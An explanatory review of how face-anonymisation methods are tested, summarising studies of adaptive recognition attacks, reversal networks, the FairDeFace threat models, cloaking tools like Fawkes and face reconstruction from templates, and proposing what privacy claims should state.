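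### Objections to borrowing recognition tests

Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) argue in *A False Sense of Privacy* that researchers have copied these tests from face recognition without asking whether they suit anonymisation. They object to the tests' choice of attacker, software and data.

In the usual test, the attacker does not adapt to the alteration. Suppose a method cuts every face into squares and always shuffles them in the same order. An ordinary recogniser fails on the result, so the method passes, but anyone who works out the order can restore the original. Hanisch and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker will learn which method a website uses and apply it to other photographs to make training data. Adapting to the alteration also helped the attacker against defaced brain scans.

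Testers also tend to choose the recogniser that does best on clear photographs. Its developers did not design it for altered photographs, and a different recogniser may work better on them.

The data in standard recognition tests can make an altered face seem more anonymous than it is. Researchers make these tests hard by including many people, similar faces and poor pictures, all of which make anonymisation easier. A blurred face may resemble dozens of people in a set of 1,000 but only one in a set of five. Attackers often have a short list, since other information about the target narrows the search.

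### What happened when the attacker adapted

Hanisch and colleagues tested ten methods of altering faces, using photographs of 1,000 celebrities. They first used several recognisers whose underlying networks had been trained only on clear photographs, but which had learned the 1,000 people from altered ones. For nine of the ten methods, these recognisers identified fewer than 30% of the faces.

The team then retrained one network, ArcFace, on altered photographs of 9,000 other people. The retrained network identified over 60% of the faces altered by three of the methods, including blurring, and its rate stayed below 30% for only three others. So an attacker gains much more from retraining the network than from enrolling altered pictures.

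Retraining did not always help. It made almost no difference against k-Same-Pixel, which averages a face with the most similar faces of other people. A network trained on clear photographs did better than a retrained one against CIAGAN, which generates a replacement face. Hanisch and colleagues suggest that the replacement faces contained little that was useful for the network to learn.

A recogniser's accuracy on clear photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on altered ones. Eigenfaces, an older technique that doesn't use a neural network, was the least accurate recogniser on clear photographs but was more accurate than most of the others on blurred ones.

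Next, the researchers reduced the number of people in steps from 1,000 to three. Identification rates rose for every method, and for most methods they rose more than the better odds of guessing could explain. Rates rose again when the researchers chose people whose altered faces were easy to tell apart. With three such people, the recogniser identified about 90% of faces altered by k-Same-Pixel, compared with about 60% for three people chosen at random and 33% expected from guessing.

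Hanisch and colleagues therefore propose that testers retrain recognisers on altered photographs, try several kinds of recogniser, and use small groups of easily distinguished people as well as random groups. These tests are meant to approximate the worst case, so they don't give a typical recognition rate. Hanisch and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments don't rank the ten methods fairly, because they set each alteration to a strength that initially produced low recognition accuracy.

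### Can an attacker restore the original face?

An attacker can also try to undo the alteration, rather than train a recogniser on altered faces. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) gives the example of a social media site that anonymises bystanders. The attacker uploads clear photographs of other people, collects the altered versions, and trains a neural network to reconstruct the clear photographs from them. The network then restores the target's altered photograph, and an ordinary recogniser compares the result with clear portraits. The attacker doesn't need to know how the site alters faces.

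Todt and colleagues trained their network on 4,500 celebrities and tested it on 300 others. Of the 15 methods they tried, 11 were at least partly reversible. Across all 15, the recognisers identified an average of 49.2% of the restored faces, while a random guess among 300 people would be right 0.3% of the time.

The table shows these results beside those of the retrained recogniser. The two studies used different settings for some methods, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

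| Method | What it does | Identified by the retrained recogniser, 1,000 people | Result of reversal, 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block permutation, pixel relocation | Shuffles parts of the picture | – | Almost as recognisable as the originals |
| DP Snow | Turns random pixels grey | Over 60% | Almost fully reversible |
| Fawkes | Makes changes that people barely notice | Over 60% | Highly reversible |
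| Gaussian blur | Smooths the face | Over 60% | Partly reversible |
| Eye mask | Puts a black bar over the eyes | 30% to 60% | Partly reversible |
| DP Samp | Rebuilds the picture from a sample of its pixels | Under 30% | Very little improvement |
| DeepPrivacy | Generates a new face | 30% to 60% | At most 15% identified |
| CIAGAN | Generates a new face | Under 30% | At most 15% identified |
| k-Same-Pixel | Averages similar faces | Under 30% | At most 15% identified |

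Reversal works best when the method leaves the information in the picture. Shuffling deletes nothing, and DP Snow leaves many pixels unchanged, with gaps the network can fill because it has learned what faces look like. DP Snow also has a mathematical privacy guarantee, but the guarantee is for two pictures that differ in one pixel. It doesn't prevent identification, because pictures of different people differ in thousands of pixels.

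The choice of reversal network matters as much as the choice of recogniser. Pix2Pix, a general image-conversion network that earlier researchers had used for reversal, could not undo the shuffling because it works on small neighbourhoods of pixels. Another network reverses the shuffling almost perfectly, so a tester who relied on Pix2Pix would have approved an unsafe method.

The attack did worse when its training pictures were blurred more or less strongly than the target picture. For eye masks and some replaced faces, a recogniser that had enrolled altered pictures did better than one given restored pictures, probably because a wrongly drawn eye harms recognition more than a missing one.

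A failed reversal doesn't establish anonymity, as the DeepPrivacy row shows. The network could not recover the original faces, yet the retrained recogniser in the other study identified at least 30% of people among 1,000. DeepPrivacy keeps the pose and background, which may have helped the recogniser. Three researchers worked on both studies, so replication by another group would be useful.

### FairDeFace and its six threat models

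Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025), in *FairDeFace*, built a common test for different methods and defined six attackers, M1 to M6.

| Threat model | Task | What the attacker has | Knows the target's sex and ethnic group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Verification | The original of the altered photograph | Yes |
| M2 | Verification | Other clear photographs of the target | Yes |
| M3 | Identification | Other clear photographs | No |
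| M4 | Identification | Only altered photographs | No |
| M5 | Identification | Other clear photographs | Yes |
| M6 | Identification | Only altered photographs | Yes |

M4 and M6 are for tools such as Fawkes. In these tests, the attacker has collected altered photographs of a person and wants to recognise them in a new, unaltered one. In the other identification tests, the attacker applies the same alteration to photographs of the suspects and trains a classifier on the results.

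The next table gives the average share of faces that the attacker failed to recognise. The verification figures are for an attacker who has the original photograph.

| Method | Verification | Identification, group unknown | Identification, group known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Pixelation | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 76% | 96% | 94% |
| DeepPrivacy | 69.5% | 97% | 94% |
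| DP Snow | 58% | 79% | 73% |
| K-Same | 42% | 94% | 93% |
| CIAGAN | 39% | 91% | 97% |
| Fawkes, highest setting | 2% | 37% | 31% |

CIAGAN ranks sixth of the seven methods on verification. On identification, it ranks fifth when the attacker doesn't know the group and first when the attacker does. Its developers could therefore present it as the best method or nearly the worst, depending on which test they reported. Some of the difference in rank may come from the photographs, because the verification averages cover four image collections for some methods and two for others.

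The choice of photographs alone can change a test's result greatly. With the same recogniser, K-Same defeated 27% of verification attempts on one collection and 79% on another.

A method can also score high in the identification columns and still leave a serious risk. When the attacker doesn't know the group, CIAGAN hides 91% of faces, so the attacker still identifies 9%. If the search covers everyone in one of the two collections, which contain 600 and 800 people, this success rate is over 50 times that of random guessing.

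These attackers are probably weaker than they could be, because they train a classifier on altered faces but leave the ArcFace network unchanged. For Hanisch and colleagues, retraining the network made the large difference. FairDeFace's attacker identified only 3% of DeepPrivacy faces when the group was unknown, while the retrained network identified at least ten times that share on different photographs.

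FairDeFace also gives evidence against choosing software by its accuracy on clear images. Face++, a commercial service, matched about 90% of unaltered pairs in each of two collections, compared with 86% and 81% for ArcFace. But in the first collection, Face++ missed 83% of faces altered by CIAGAN, while ArcFace missed 46%. A tester who chose Face++ for its accuracy on unaltered faces would have reported much stronger privacy than one who used ArcFace.

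An average can also hide poor protection for particular groups. In verification tests with ArcFace, most of the methods protected Black men least. Some methods cannot process every photograph, because they must first detect the face. CIAGAN failed on 15% of photographs and Fawkes on 28%, and both often failed more for Asian women and Black men. A test that leaves out these photographs overstates how well the tool protects its users, because the people in them get no protection.

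### Cloaking photographs before posting them

Fawkes is a cloaking tool that changes a photograph slightly, so that friends can still recognise the person but a face recogniser produces a misleading template. If a company builds its gallery from cloaked photographs, a new, uncloaked picture of the person should fail to match.

The 2% verification result is a poor measure of Fawkes because the test compares a cloaked photograph with its own original, and the two are almost identical. Matching them is easier than matching two ordinary photographs of one person, which ArcFace failed to do 17% of the time. The identification tests are closer to Fawkes's intended use. Cloaking raised the attacker's failure rate from 17% to 37% when the group was unknown, so it gave some protection, but the attacker still recognised most people.

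Fawkes's developers suggested that protection would fall by only a few percentage points against a different recogniser, but Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues found a drop of several tens of percentage points. They note that some versions of ArcFace came out after the first version of Fawkes, which may explain part of the drop.

They also cite *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2021), a reply to cloaking which found that such changes generally fail against later recognisers, even ones not trained to resist them. This is a serious problem for photographs already online. A user can cloak new photographs with a better tool, but a company that has saved the old ones can process them again whenever its software improves, so a test on the day of posting cannot show how long the protection will last.

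### Faces rebuilt from templates

A stolen database of face templates can reveal who is in it, although some companies have claimed that it would reveal nothing sensitive because a template is only a list of numbers. An attacker who has the recogniser that made the templates can compare them directly with templates of known people. Other services use incompatible templates, so the attacker must turn the numbers back into a face before searching those services.

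Most earlier studies tested the rebuilt face with the same recogniser that produced the template. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* reports results for both steps of a real attack: searching with a second recogniser and choosing a match by eye.

Four reconstruction methods gave very different results. On the research team's own recognisers, the best method put a real photograph of the right person on the candidate list at least 80% of the time. The next best reached 40%, and only with fewer than 50 people enrolled. The best method succeeded less than 5% of the time on two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Rekognition, with 5,000 people enrolled. Both services returned at most five candidates and applied a hidden threshold, so the right person may sometimes have ranked high but scored too low to appear.

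Two hundred participants tried to pick the right person from five candidates supplied by the team's own recognisers. With the best reconstruction method, they were right 50% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. They were more confident about two other methods, which produced more realistic faces but fewer correct matches. A convincing picture could therefore lead an attacker to accuse the wrong person.

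If the two steps are independent, an 80% chance of appearing on the list and a 50% chance of being picked give a 40% chance of success. With a 4% chance of appearing, the success rate falls to 2%. That is a small risk for one person, but a leak of a million templates would expose about 20,000 people. The result also matters for cloaking, because some proposed tools ask users to share their templates with one another for better protection.

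### What researchers measure in 2026

The survey by Wei and colleagues, published in July 2026, found 69 different metrics for privacy, usefulness and image quality in papers on hiding faces. Only three were used to evaluate about a quarter or more of the methods, and 60 were used for fewer than 10%.

Of the three common metrics, only the attack success rate measures privacy. The other two measure how the picture looks. The attack success rate, used for about 36% of methods, is usually the share of faces that a recogniser fails to match or assigns to the wrong person. The "attack" is on the recogniser, so a high rate is good for privacy. Only about 15% of methods have been tested on human observers, though a person who knows the target may recognise a face that software misses.

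The survey also found 66 datasets in use. FFHQ, a popular collection for testing generated faces, doesn't record who the people are, so testers can't use it to measure how often a search finds the right person.

Wei and colleagues call for shared benchmarks with standard metrics, including distances between templates and acceptance rates at fixed false match rates. Such benchmarks would make papers easier to compare, but the test would still be weak unless it also specified an attacker who adapts to the alteration.

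### The case for keeping the standard tests

To run a standard test, a developer can download a recogniser, apply it to a public dataset and have a result the same day, without training a model. If two papers use the same recogniser, photographs and threshold, readers can compare their results directly.

Results from tests with adaptive attackers are harder to compare because they depend on the tester's skill. A weak reversal network can make a bad method look safe, as Pix2Pix did with shuffled faces, and developers have little incentive to build strong attacks on their own products.

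The standard test, which uses ordinary software, also suits a common kind of attacker. Someone who uploads a blurred photograph to a face search engine will probably not retrain a neural network first. But this person can look through the results, so the test is suitable only if it reports ranks as well as matches at a threshold.

If ordinary software can recognise an altered face, a better attacker can too, so failing the standard test is strong evidence against a method. Passing is much weaker evidence that the method protects anonymity, particularly for a released dataset, which attackers can keep for years. It therefore makes sense to use the standard test to reject poor methods with little effort, and to save more demanding attacks for those that pass.

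### What a privacy claim needs to state

A claim that an altered face is anonymous should give enough detail for a reader to judge which attackers it covers:

- The photographs the attacker has, which may be the original, other clear pictures of the target, or only altered ones.
- Whether the attacker knows the alteration, has retrained a recogniser on altered faces, and has tried to reverse it.
- The recognisers and their versions, with the false match rate at the threshold and the share of targets who appear near the top of a ranked list.
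- The number of people searched, how the tester chose them, and how often a guess would be right.
- The share of photographs that the method could not alter, and the results for the groups it protects least.

An attack on DeepPrivacy using a network trained to restore faces identified at most 15% of targets among 300 celebrities. A different attack identified at least 30% among 1,000, so the evidence doesn't support calling the altered faces anonymous.
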